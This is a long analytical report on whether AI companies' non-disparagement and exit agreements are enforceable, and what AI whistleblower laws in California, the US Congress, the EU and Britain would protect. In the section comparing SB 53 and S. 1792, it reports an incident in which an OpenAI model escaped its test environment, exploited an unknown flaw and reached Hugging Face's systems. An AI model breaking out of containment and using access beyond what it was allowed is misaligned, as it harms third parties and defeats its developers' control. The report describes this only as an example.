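| Meta, Wynn-Williams's 2017 agreement | On leaving | Severance | Still in force more than seven years later | Not publicly known | None reported; damages of $50,000 per material breach | Emergency order against her in March 2025 |
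| xAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | No known case |

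## Would a court enforce these terms?

OpenAI dropped its exit terms before any court could rule on them. A former employee would probably have had the stronger case under the law of California, where the company is based. OpenAI's best arguments would have relied on the law of Delaware, where it had registered the companies that held the equity. The First Amendment would not have decided the case, because it limits the government's power over speech, and people may generally promise a private company to keep quiet.

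The promise not to criticise was less unusual than the threat to equity. American and British courts enforce such promises when the person making them received something in return, although several laws make exceptions.

### A new promise for something already earned

A contract normally needs consideration, which means that each side gives the other something of value. A company that offers only what it already owes provides no consideration. Under section 1605 of California's Civil Code, a benefit counts as consideration only if the person receiving it was "not lawfully entitled" to it already.

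The only benefit OpenAI's release offered employees was keeping their vested units. If an employee already owned $2 million of units outright, OpenAI gave the employee nothing in return for the promise of silence, and a court should not enforce that promise. Even $50,000 in severance would have largely solved this problem for OpenAI, because courts rarely ask whether a price was fair.

OpenAI would have answered that the 60-day rule meant nobody owned the units outright, so an employee who signed gained something worth $2 million. That is a serious argument for the waiver of legal claims, but a much weaker one for the ban on criticism, which OpenAI could justify only through its power to decide whether a release was acceptable.

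Courts in both states expect a company to use that kind of discretion in good faith, and Delaware does not let a company agreement remove this duty. A judge could well decide that OpenAI broke it by adding a lifelong ban on criticism. But Delaware judges apply the duty sparingly, and OpenAI could have argued that people with millions of dollars at stake had every reason to ask what the release would contain.

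Employees who had already signed could have argued economic duress, which in California requires a wrongful threat that leaves a reasonable person no real alternative. In *Rich & Whillock v. Ashton Development* (1984), a developer owed an excavation firm about $72,000 and made a final offer of $50,000 in exchange for a release of the rest. The firm was close to ruin and signed. A California appeal court later let it recover the balance.

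An OpenAI employee's position was similar in that the company was using something it arguably already owed them as leverage. But few OpenAI engineers were close to financial ruin, so most could have refused, kept their claim to the units and sued. The threat also had to be wrongful, which would depend partly on whether OpenAI believed its own reading of the agreement. Its emails about "doing things by the book" suggest that some staff did.

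The paragraph in which employees confirmed they were signing voluntarily would not have ruled out duress, because someone under duress would sign that too. Delay was a bigger danger to their claim, because duress gives the victim a right to cancel the contract, and someone who signed, sold units in two tender offers and objected three years later might have lost that right.

OpenAI's seven-day deadline was close to the minimum in California, where a departing employee must get at least five business days to consult a lawyer about a separation agreement. Federal law requires at least 21 days for people aged 40 or over to consider giving up age discrimination claims. If a company allows less time, the waiver of those claims is unenforceable, but the rest of the waiver can still be valid.

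California also forbids separation agreements that stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. A former employee could have spoken about harassment or unpaid wages whatever the release said. This rule would not have protected someone who wanted to describe a rushed but legal safety test.

### Are vested units wages?

Two rules in California's Labor Code could have made OpenAI's threat unlawful in itself. Under section 206.5, an employer cannot make a worker sign a release to receive wages that are already due, and any such release is void. Under section 221, an employer cannot take back wages it has paid. Both rules would apply only if vested profit participation units were wages.

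Courts have differed on whether equity counts as wages under California law. In *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999), a federal appeals court held that stock options were not wages because they were not money. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), however, the California Supreme Court applied the wage rules to restricted stock. It held that a stockbroker who resigned before his shares vested had not earned them, so the company could keep them. That reasoning helps a former employee whose units had vested, because it suggests that equity is earned when it vests.

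OpenAI could have used *Schachter* too. The decision lets a pay plan set conditions for earning equity, and OpenAI could have argued that the 60-day rule was one of them. But if an employer could declare that pay is not earned until the worker signs a release, section 206.5 would protect almost nobody. A California judge would probably have been reluctant to accept the argument, although profit units differ enough from both stock and options to leave some doubt.

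The clause that let OpenAI recover a former employee's equity after a breach had a separate weakness. California courts strike down a fixed sum for breach of contract if it bears no reasonable relation to the harm the parties could have expected. Under OpenAI's clause, the sum depended on how much equity the speaker held, so a former employee with $2 million in units would have owed ten times as much as a colleague with $200,000 for the same remark. That is hard to defend as an estimate of damage to OpenAI's reputation. The company could still have claimed any loss it could prove, which might have been very little for a single interview.

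### What Delaware allows companies to withhold

Delaware courts are far more willing to let a company keep or take back money from people who leave. The leading case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* (2024). Six partners in a financial services firm resigned in 2010 and 2011 and joined competitors within a year. Their partnership agreement spread part of what they were due over four years and cancelled the remaining payments if they competed. The firm withheld sums from just under $100,000 to more than $5 million.

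The Court of Chancery found the terms unreasonable, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision under the employee choice doctrine. Judges check whether a ban on competing is reasonable because it can deprive someone of their livelihood. If a term only makes competing expensive, the person is still free to choose, so judges enforce it like any other term unless there is bad faith or something similarly extreme. Cantor Fitzgerald's internal documents suggest that it used its power to withhold payments against about 40% of former partners.

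The ruling might have applied only to wealthy partners and money not yet paid. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, was unsure, so it asked the Delaware Supreme Court about the case of Robert Rutledge, who had managed an auto parts plant in Florida on a salary of $109,000. After he left for a competitor, his old employer, LKQ, demanded the proceeds of eight years of stock awards, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. In *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge* (2024), the Delaware court answered that the employee choice doctrine also covers ordinary employees, and even vested stock that the employee has sold.

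These decisions would have helped OpenAI defend its terms. Delaware law expressly allows penalties and forfeitures in the agreements of limited liability companies, and OpenAI's employees held their units through two such companies. A footnote in the *Cantor Fitzgerald* opinion describes an even closer case, in which the firm withheld a partner's initial payment because he refused to sign a release of claims. The Court of Chancery sided with the firm, and he did not appeal. That ruling supports OpenAI's demand for a waiver, but the footnote doesn't mention any promise to stay silent.

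Neither decision settles whether a company can make a former employee lose money for criticising it. Cantor Fitzgerald's partners had also promised not to make disparaging comments to the media, and they would have lost the same payments for breaking that promise. The lower court found the partners' restrictions too broad to enforce. The Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture for competing and did not need to rule on the other promises.

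OpenAI could have argued that judges have always been more suspicious of limits on competition than of limits on criticism. If a company may charge people for competing, it can arguably charge them for giving a hostile interview too. A former researcher would still be free to speak at a known price, just as Rutledge was free to take a new job.

The best reply is that OpenAI's employees didn't have that choice before they did the work. Cantor Fitzgerald's partners and Rutledge agreed in advance to terms that spelled out what they would lose and why, while OpenAI's staff first saw the ban on criticism when they left. The length of the ban also matters, because OpenAI's lasted for life, whereas Rutledge had to stay away from competitors for nine months and the partners for up to four years.

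A former employee could also argue that silence harms the public, though this is less convincing than it sounds. The Delaware judges stressed that a forfeiture does not deprive the public of anyone's services, and the employee could reply that a researcher who keeps quiet to save their equity does deprive the public of their criticism. But a partner who stays out of the market to keep a payment also deprives the public of their services, and the judges did not count that loss.

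The court in Rutledge's case left one exception open, saying that a clawback might need closer review if it was "so extreme in duration and financial hardship" that an unsophisticated person had no real choice. Kokotajlo's situation fits the duration and hardship part fairly well, since he faced a lifetime ban and the loss of about 85% of his family's wealth. A company would argue that a researcher with $2 million in equity is sophisticated, but an expert in machine learning may know no more about partnership law than a plant manager does.

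The outcome would therefore have depended heavily on which state's law applied. The Delaware court's survey lists California among the states that review forfeitures for reasonableness. Section 925 of California's Labor Code also lets employees who live and work in the state reject another state's law if the employer imposed it as a condition of employment, unless their own lawyer negotiated the term. A California employee who simply signed the standard equity papers would have had a good chance of having California law apply.

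### Labour law and the limits of McLaren Macomb

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces the right of American employees to act together over their pay and conditions. In *McLaren Macomb* (February 2023), a case about a Michigan hospital that had offered severance to furloughed staff, the Board held that an employer breaks the law merely by offering severance terms that broadly ban criticism or require secrecy. An employee can complain without having signed the agreement or suffered any loss. Under this ruling, OpenAI could have been liable for sending its release even to someone who refused to sign it.

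The decision leaves out many of the people who know most about AI risk. The law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) notes that these rights belong to employees who are not supervisors, whether or not their workplace has a union. The law treats someone as a supervisor if, for example, they use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct others. A research engineer with no staff would normally have the right to complain, but Jan Leike, who co-led a team at OpenAI, almost certainly would not.

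The right also covers working conditions more clearly than dangers to the public. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), television technicians in a pay dispute handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes, without mentioning the dispute. The US Supreme Court held that the station could fire them for disloyalty. A former employee who calls OpenAI reckless with humanity's future is in much the same position. They would have a better claim to protection if they said that managers made the safety team work through the night to meet a launch date.

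OpenAI's release made an exception for employees' collective rights under labour law. That would have helped the company, but perhaps not enough, because a departing engineer could hardly be expected to know which remarks a phrase like "protected concerted activity" covers.

A federal appeals court upheld the result in *McLaren Macomb* without endorsing the new standard, which remained the Board's rule, according to the law firm Fredrikson. In April 2026 the Board applied the standard to Prime Communications, a phone retailer whose non-disparagement terms were meant to be "as broad as possible", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NLRB Reaffirms Limits on Severance Agreements* (2026). The Board followed the standard only because it lacked the three votes it traditionally requires to overturn a precedent (Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now* (2026)).

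The Board gained those votes on 17 August 2026, when James Macy joined and gave Republicans a 3–1 majority, according to HR Law Watch's *NLRB Composition Shifts With Macy’s Arrival* (2026). Nine days later the Board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, issued a memo listing precedents she wanted to challenge. She had already asked the Board to overrule *McLaren Macomb* in a case involving Valley Radiology, a medical practice, according to Foley & Lardner's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* (2026). Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports that the new majority has since reversed a different precedent, on workers' outbursts. The Board does not appear to have ruled on *McLaren Macomb* by early December, but an AI company drafting exit papers today has good reason to expect looser rules.

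Even under the current standard, employers face mild consequences. The Board can order a company to stop using the terms and to tell employees about the order, but it cannot fine the company. Employees normally have only six months to file a charge, so the decision is of little use to someone who learns years later that their agreement was unlawful.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

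Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prohibits anyone from impeding a person's report of a possible securities violation to the agency. Enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against such a report breaks the rule. The rule also applies to private companies.

In July 2024 a lawyer for one or more anonymous whistleblowers, Stephen Kohn, asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI under this rule. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) sets out four alleged violations:

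- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they could give confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep secret agreements that themselves broke securities law.
- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper one and make it tell past and current staff about their rights. He also wanted the agency to order OpenAI to correct its "culture of secrecy".

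The exit release that Vox published let employees file charges with government agencies and give them information, which is hard to reconcile with the allegation that they needed permission. But Kohn's complaint also covered employment and other agreements, which may have been more restrictive. The release better supports the allegation about rewards, because employees gave up any money that might come from a report to an agency. That matters because the SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in large cases, and people who may lose their careers by reporting are likely to need the money.

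The SEC has punished similar terms before, including in cases where nobody had enforced them. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a confidentiality statement, though the agency did not know of KBR ever using it to stop a report. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately owned energy company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. OpenAI's statement that it never cancelled any equity would therefore not have been a complete defence, nor would withdrawing the terms.

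Some companies have paid larger penalties. The investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million in 2023, partly because it had withheld deferred pay from departing employees until they stated that they had filed no complaints with the government. J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million in January 2024 over agreements with its clients. Even $18 million is only twelve times the average stock-based pay of an OpenAI employee, so a fine alone would have meant little to the company.

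OpenAI said in response to the complaint that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. In August 2024, Grassley asked the company how many SEC investigations it had faced since the start of 2023 and what came of them. No public answer or penalty seems to have followed. The SEC normally keeps investigations confidential and often closes them without an announcement, so this does not prove that it took no interest. It generally has five years to seek a penalty, so it could still act on the 2024 agreements until 2029.

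A penalty would not have freed former staff to criticise OpenAI in public, because Rule 21F-17 protects only reports to the SEC about possible violations of securities law. A researcher who believed that OpenAI had misled investors about its safety testing could have used the rule to report this to the SEC, but it would not have protected them if they told a newspaper. The whistleblowers' lawyers also cited the Defend Trade Secrets Act, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*. That law lets people reveal trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or disclosures about dangers that break no law.

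### A lifetime ban under British law

Google DeepMind's London staff agreed to their ban on criticism when they joined. The job was the consideration for that promise, so they could not argue that they received nothing in return. Their main protection is section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996, which makes any agreement between a worker and an employer void to the extent that it stops the worker from making a protected disclosure. The Act also covers former workers.

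British law protects reports on more subjects than most American whistleblower laws do. A worker is protected when reporting a danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law or the danger is in another country. The worker must reasonably believe that the report is in the public interest.

Section 43J still leaves most of a lifetime ban in place. A protected disclosure has to contain information, not just an opinion. "Google is reckless" would probably fail that test, while "Google released the model after it failed two safety tests" could pass. Workers can go to their employer or the appropriate regulator fairly easily. Before going to a newspaper, they must generally have raised the matter with one of those first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. They must also not be going to the newspaper for personal gain, which could be a problem for someone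 who sells a memoir.

Section 43J may protect some of Sofia Liguori's statements about Google but not others. It probably doesn't protect her view that the company's contracts with Israel and the Pentagon were wrong, because that is an opinion about public facts. Her account of a consultancy's warning that Project Nimbus could contribute to human rights violations is more likely to be protected, because it contains information about possible harm to people. She had also raised the project inside Google before she resigned, although a court might not treat messages to colleagues as a report to her employer.

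Google would have struggled to enforce the rest of the ban. To win substantial damages, it would have had to show that one former engineer's opinion had caused a financial loss, which is hard for a company of Google's size. It could have asked for an injunction instead, but British judges must give weight to freedom of expression, and they normally block publication in advance only if the company shows that it is likely to win at trial.

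Courts do sometimes grant orders blocking publication. In *ABC v Telegraph Media Group* (2018), the Court of Appeal temporarily stopped a newspaper from publishing allegations by employees who had signed confidentiality agreements. The judges gave weight to the employees' independent legal advice and substantial payments. Neel Nanda's agreement with Anthropic resembled those settlements, since he had a lawyer and a cash payment. A lifetime ban on criticism in a standard employment contract would look much harder to enforce.

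### Why a doubtful clause can still work

Suppose a lawyer tells a former OpenAI employee with $2 million in vested equity that they have an 80% chance of defeating the clause. Given the 20% chance of losing the equity, speaking out would cost them $400,000 on average, before legal fees, while staying silent risks nothing. Someone who only wants to give an interview gains no money by winning, so even very good odds may not persuade them to speak.

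The company has much less to lose. If a judge finds a clause void, the company usually can't enforce it, which leaves the company roughly where it would have been without the clause. By then, the clause may have kept hundreds of people quiet. Regulators can increase the company's risk by punishing it simply for using unlawful terms, as the SEC does, but only when those terms restrict the kinds of report that the regulators' rules protect.

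The terms on arbitration costs and lawyers' fees in OpenAI's release made a test case even more expensive. California courts often refuse to make employees pay arbitration costs that they would not face in court, so the cost-sharing term may have been unenforceable as well. But the employee would have had to hire a lawyer to argue this. They also could not have used a California law that lets judges quickly dismiss weak lawsuits over speech on public issues, because it applies in court and not in private arbitration.

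Arbitration also keeps disputes out of public view, which is why Sayidali and colleagues welcome proposals in Congress to stop AI companies from requiring it in whistleblower cases. If a former employee had beaten OpenAI in arbitration, the result would not have been binding in anyone else's case, and the next person given the same seven-day deadline might never have heard about it.

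## What do AI whistleblower laws add?

Since OpenAI's exit terms became public, California has passed a whistleblower law for AI workers and the EU has extended an older one to AI. Members of Congress and the British government have proposed further changes. The whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report to a government. They do little for someone who criticises a company in an interview or a blog post, which OpenAI's terms prohibited.

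OpenAI's 2024 release already let former employees give information to state and federal agencies. The newer laws also forbid companies from punishing someone for such a report, in some cases even when the danger reported is not illegal.

An invented case helps to compare them. Ana tests models for dangerous capabilities at a large AI company in California. She is about to resign and has promised never to criticise the company. She believes its newest model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, but as far as she knows the company has broken no law. She could tell a regulator, an outside safety group such as METR, or a newspaper.

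| Measure and status | People covered | What they may report | To whom | Contract terms that forbid the report | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees; only certain safety staff for risks that break no law | Breaches of law; danger from a "catastrophic" risk | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | The company may not make or enforce them | Damages, court orders, legal fees; fines up to $10,000 |
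| US bill S. 1792, not enacted | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law; poor response to a "substantial and specific danger"; security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, some colleagues | They cannot waive rights under the bill | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees |
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal AI law | Not stated in the sponsor's summary | Not stated in the summary | Much the same as S. 1792 |
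| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others | Breaches of the AI Act | Employer and authorities; the public under certain conditions | They cannot waive rights under the directive | Compensation and other remedies under national law |
| British plan of November 2026 | Victims of crime or workplace harassment | What happened to them | Anyone | They would no longer silence victims | Not yet published |

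### California's SB 53

A year after the "right to warn" letter, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues advised California in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that whistleblower protections could reveal more than AI companies choose to publish. Lawrence Lessig, the lawyer for the letter's signatories, reviewed a draft of the report. SB 53 adopted key elements of it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

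SB 53 applies to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, or have begun such a training run. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have crossed the computing threshold, and only OpenAI met both tests, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Larger training runs have probably brought other companies under the law since then.

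Ana's fear has to count as a "catastrophic risk". Section 1107 of California's Labor Code defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
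- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

A biological weapon fits this definition easily. The threshold concerns the size of the harm, not its likelihood, so Ana does not have to show that 51 people will probably die. But she needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is "specific and substantial".

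Many serious dangers fall outside the definition. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a model could threaten hundreds of people through separate incidents without meeting it. A medical chatbot that gave fatal advice to one patient at a time would be an example. The definition also excludes human-directed cyberattacks of any size and lawful federal government activity, so it would not help a Californian engineer who shared Sofia Liguori's objection to Google's Pentagon contract.

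Only a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", may report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Ana's job probably qualifies. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the phrase could cover everyone who works on information security or only a small part of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The definition does not mention former employees, so Ana would be wise to report before her last day. An earlier version of the bill covered contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test their models, but lawmakers removed them, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

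Section 1107.1 protects Ana if she tells the state attorney general, a "federal authority", a manager or another covered employee with the power to investigate. It does not protect her if she tells METR or a newspaper, even when the danger is imminent. It is also unclear what the attorney general could do with her report, since the office has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law.

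SB 53 forbids a company from even making a contract that blocks these reports, which is stronger than letting a court void the contract later. But this rule would probably have allowed OpenAI's 2024 release, because the release made an exception for reports to agencies. A company could comply with SB 53 today and still make Ana promise never to criticise it in public.

If the company punishes Ana, she only has to show that her report contributed to its decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can also issue a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees. For someone with $2 million in vested equity, an early order protecting it could be worth more than damages several years later. The state's fine of up to $10,000 matters much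 less, because it is at most 0.002% of revenue for any company with the extra duties.

### When a company breaks its own safety rules

SB 53 probably helps most when a company has broken its own safety rules. Companies subject to the law's extra duties must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. In Jacob Hilton's example of rushed safety tests, OpenAI would have broken a voluntary promise but perhaps no law. The same conduct could now breach state law if it violated the published framework. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe this had happened could report it to a government agency, whether or not they worked on safety.

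The same goes for materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This better fits what employees know, because an engineer may be certain that the company skipped a test but not know how many people the untested model might harm.

These companies must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company, with monthly updates on any investigation. Officers and directors must see the reports at least quarterly, except any report that accuses them personally. OpenAI's own policy does not guarantee updates or board review for safety concerns, so its covered staff in California may do better to rely on the statute.

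The Institute for Law & AI notes that a covered employee may use the internal channel in "good faith", but the ban on retaliation requires "reasonable cause". An honest employee with weak evidence could follow the process correctly and still lose protection if the company works out who they are.

### The federal bills

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in 2025, about a year after OpenAI's exit terms became public. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley linked the bill to AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements.

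The bill covers more people and less severe dangers than SB 53. It protects former employees and contractors, so Ana would not have to report before her last day. She would need to reasonably believe that her company had failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Federal employees have used the "substantial and specific" standard for decades, and courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

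A recent incident shows how SB 53 and S. 1792 differ. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment, exploited an unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under SB 53, an employee who saw this coming would have had to argue that the escape could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which is a lot to claim about a break-in at one company. Under S. 1792, the employee could simply have described a specific danger to public safety that managers were ignoring.

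S. 1792 would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced AI system. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI punished him for giving the board a memo on that subject. The bill would probably have covered his memo if directors count as people "working for the employer" with authority to act.

The bill's weak spot is the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete it, because no other federal whistleblower law contains it and a company could cite any cosmetic response as a defence. They fear that a whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company responded poorly. This somewhat overstates the problem, since the bill requires only a reasonable belief. But Ana could still be unprotected if she went to a regulator on the day she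 found the danger, before her company had a chance to respond. That would push people to report internally first, which the bill does not otherwise require.

Under the bill, Ana could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. The bill does not mention outside safety groups or newspapers. If the company retaliated, she could complain to the Department of Labor and, after 180 days without a final decision, take the case to a federal jury. No contract could waive these rights or require her to go to arbitration first.

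Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress treats that bill as essential to pass, which gave the protections a much better chance of a vote. S. 1792 had not advanced since it was referred to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced, according to BillTrack50 (2025).

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Its whistleblower section covers reports of violations of federal AI law, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. By that description, Ana could not use it, because she knows of no violation. Trahan's office says in *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) that the draft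 would turn leading state whistleblower laws into national standards. But SB 53 protects some reports of danger even when nobody has broken a law, and the summary mentions no equivalent.

For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically target AI model development. If a court decided that these laws included SB 53's whistleblower section, Ana would be worse off than she is now. Hilton's employee would probably lose less, because the draft would make it a federal requirement for large companies to comply with their safety frameworks.

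Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill developed from the draft, on 23 July. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. No federal whistleblower law for AI workers appears to have passed by early December.

### Europe's directive and reporting channel

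The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Since 2 August 2026 these have included the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European AI Office, which supervises the most powerful models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Gitau and colleagues call it the world's first such channel dedicated to AI.

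The directive covers only breaches of the law, but it might still protect Ana. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from their most capable general-purpose models. A company whose model can help an amateur make a biological weapon might therefore have breached the Act if it has not dealt with the risk properly. Ana would need reasonable grounds to believe that the company had breached the Act. Ordinary whistleblower protection becomes more useful as laws place more duties on AI companies, because fewer serious dangers remain legal.

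The directive is the only measure here that could protect Ana if she gave a newspaper information about an AI danger. She would normally have to report to the authorities first and wait up to three months, or six in some cases. She could go straight to the newspaper if she reasonably believed that the danger was imminent or obvious, or that the authorities would probably not deal with the breach. The directive's preamble mentions civil society organisations alongside the media, so she could probably tell METR under the same conditions.

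She can send a report to the AI Office from San Francisco, but she would have much less protection there than a colleague in a Paris or Dublin office. The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, and a European court could do little about equity held through an American company.

### The British plan to restrict NDAs

In late November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced changes that would let victims of crime or workplace harassment speak to anyone, even if they have signed an NDA. Days later, Sarah Wynn-Williams asked the government to go further in the Orwell lecture in London. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, she said that AI insiders also need protection from contracts that silence them.

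Wynn-Williams could not discuss her own case in the lecture because the emergency order Meta obtained in 2025 still restricts her. Earlier in 2026, she followed legal advice and sat silently on stage at the Hay literary festival. She is suing Meta over the restrictions, and Meta calls the lawsuit a ploy to sell more books.

If Ana worked in Britain, the plan would help her only if the danger she had discovered involved a crime against her. Otherwise, she would have to rely on the existing British protection for reporting danger, which is limited for people who go to the press.

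Burnham's approach is still closer to what someone in Ana's position needs, because it lets the victim tell anyone, whereas whistleblower laws limit the audience. But his plan covers only crime and harassment, not the AI dangers that whistleblower laws cover. Combining the two would let Ana talk to METR or a newspaper about a dangerous model.

Lawmakers could void non-disparagement agreements where they cover AI risk and leave confidentiality agreements in force. Wynn-Williams's demand to "ban NDAs" goes too far if taken literally, because AI companies have real secrets to protect.

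Wynn-Williams also wants the change to apply to agreements people have already signed. That is harder to justify for someone who took a large payment with a lawyer's help than for DeepMind staff whose standard employment contract included the ban. A new rule could treat the two cases differently.

Ana's options are as follows, assuming for the two European rows that she works there.

| Measure | A regulator | An outside safety group | A newspaper |
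|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, at least until she leaves | No | No |
| S. 1792, if enacted | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company responded badly | No | No |
| Great American AI Act, if enacted as summarised | No, because no law is broken | No | No |
| EU directive | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act | Same, and under the conditions for going public | Same, and under the conditions for going public |
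| British plan | No new protection | No new protection | No new protection |

"No" means the measure doesn't protect her. A lack of protection doesn't make the conversation illegal, but the company could try to enforce her promise. New York's general whistleblower law also protects reports of serious dangers even when no law has been broken, and it covers contractors.

### Equity threats and the bills

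Neither S. 1792 nor SB 53 mentions equity. S. 1792 forbids discrimination in the terms of someone's "post-employment", which might cover shutting a former employee out of a tender offer. Sayidali and colleagues think a court might read the federal proposals that way but might also consider equity in a private company too speculative to value. They want Congress to add one sentence saying that an equity clawback is unlawful retaliation.

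That would protect people who have already reported something. It would not have stopped OpenAI's standard exit letter, because S. 1792 forbids only threats made because of a report, and the company sent the letter to departing staff whether or not they had reported anything. Gitau and colleagues propose a better remedy, modelled on the securities regulator's rule against impeding reports. Under their proposal, it would be unlawful merely to have an agreement that someone could reasonably understand as restricting a protected report. A company could comply by adding a clear exception for such reports while keeping its ban on public criticism.

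How much a successful whistleblower would recover also depends on whether the court counts equity as back pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median engineer pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it equity. If an engineer lost a year's pay and the court counted only the cash, doubled back pay would come to about $557,000, which only replaces what the engineer lost. If the court counted the equity too, the award would be about $1.1 million. Courts disagree about whether back pay includes equity, so Gitau and colleagues want the bill to say that it does.

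They also propose a fine of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. A fine that large would be hard to ignore, but it could be far out of proportion to a minor act of retaliation, so much would depend on how the Department of Labor used its discretion.

The bill would not cover some of the people who know most about a model. METR's staff may test it under METR's agreement with the developer, but they are neither the developer's employees nor its paid contractors. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They would also give foreign workers whose employers withdraw their visa sponsorship in retaliation permission to work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending.

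Their most ambitious proposal would let people go public if earlier reports had failed, if reporting would be futile or risky, or if the danger was imminent and serious. It resembles the EU rule and the fourth principle of the "right to warn" letter, but it excludes classified information. They argue that it would burden companies less than detailed safety regulation. That is doubtful where secrets are involved, since a mistaken disclosure can't be taken back. The proposal would be easier to defend if employees had to go to a technically competent authority first, except in a real emergency.

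### A whistleblower office with rewards

A report to the California attorney general may go to someone who knows little about AI. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) proposes a central office for the whole industry, with enough staff and money to sort and investigate reports. People could report anonymously through a lawyer or an online platform. The office would also advise people who are unsure whether they have enough evidence, which would help someone trying to interpret a phrase like "specific and substantial".

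The office would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of any penalty that resulted from their report, as American financial regulators do. The securities regulator's programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. This is good evidence that such an office can work where there are many enforceable rules and large fines, but AI law currently has fewer of both.

At SB 53's maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation, the reward would be $100,000 to $300,000. Someone who risked $2 million in vested equity would get back at most 15% of it. The Great American AI Act would allow fines of up to $1 million a day, so a violation that lasted 100 days could bring a reward of $10 million to $30 million. Ana would receive nothing in either case, because there is no penalty for a danger that breaks no law.

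Large rewards also attract weak reports that staff must read, and a fine that grows every day gives an insider a reason to wait before reporting. Congress could discourage waiting by paying less to people who delayed. It could also pay a fixed sum for a warning that proved accurate and important even if no violation occurred, but officials would have to judge importance without a fine as a benchmark.

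### Audits that hide who reported

Even an anonymous report can expose the person who made it. Suppose Ana reports test results to a regulator, and inspectors arrive at her company two weeks later. If only four people knew about the results, managers have a short list of suspects. In *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, Richter and Kusner (2026) propose that regulators choose which companies to audit partly at random, so that managers cannot tell whether a report or chance brought the inspectors.

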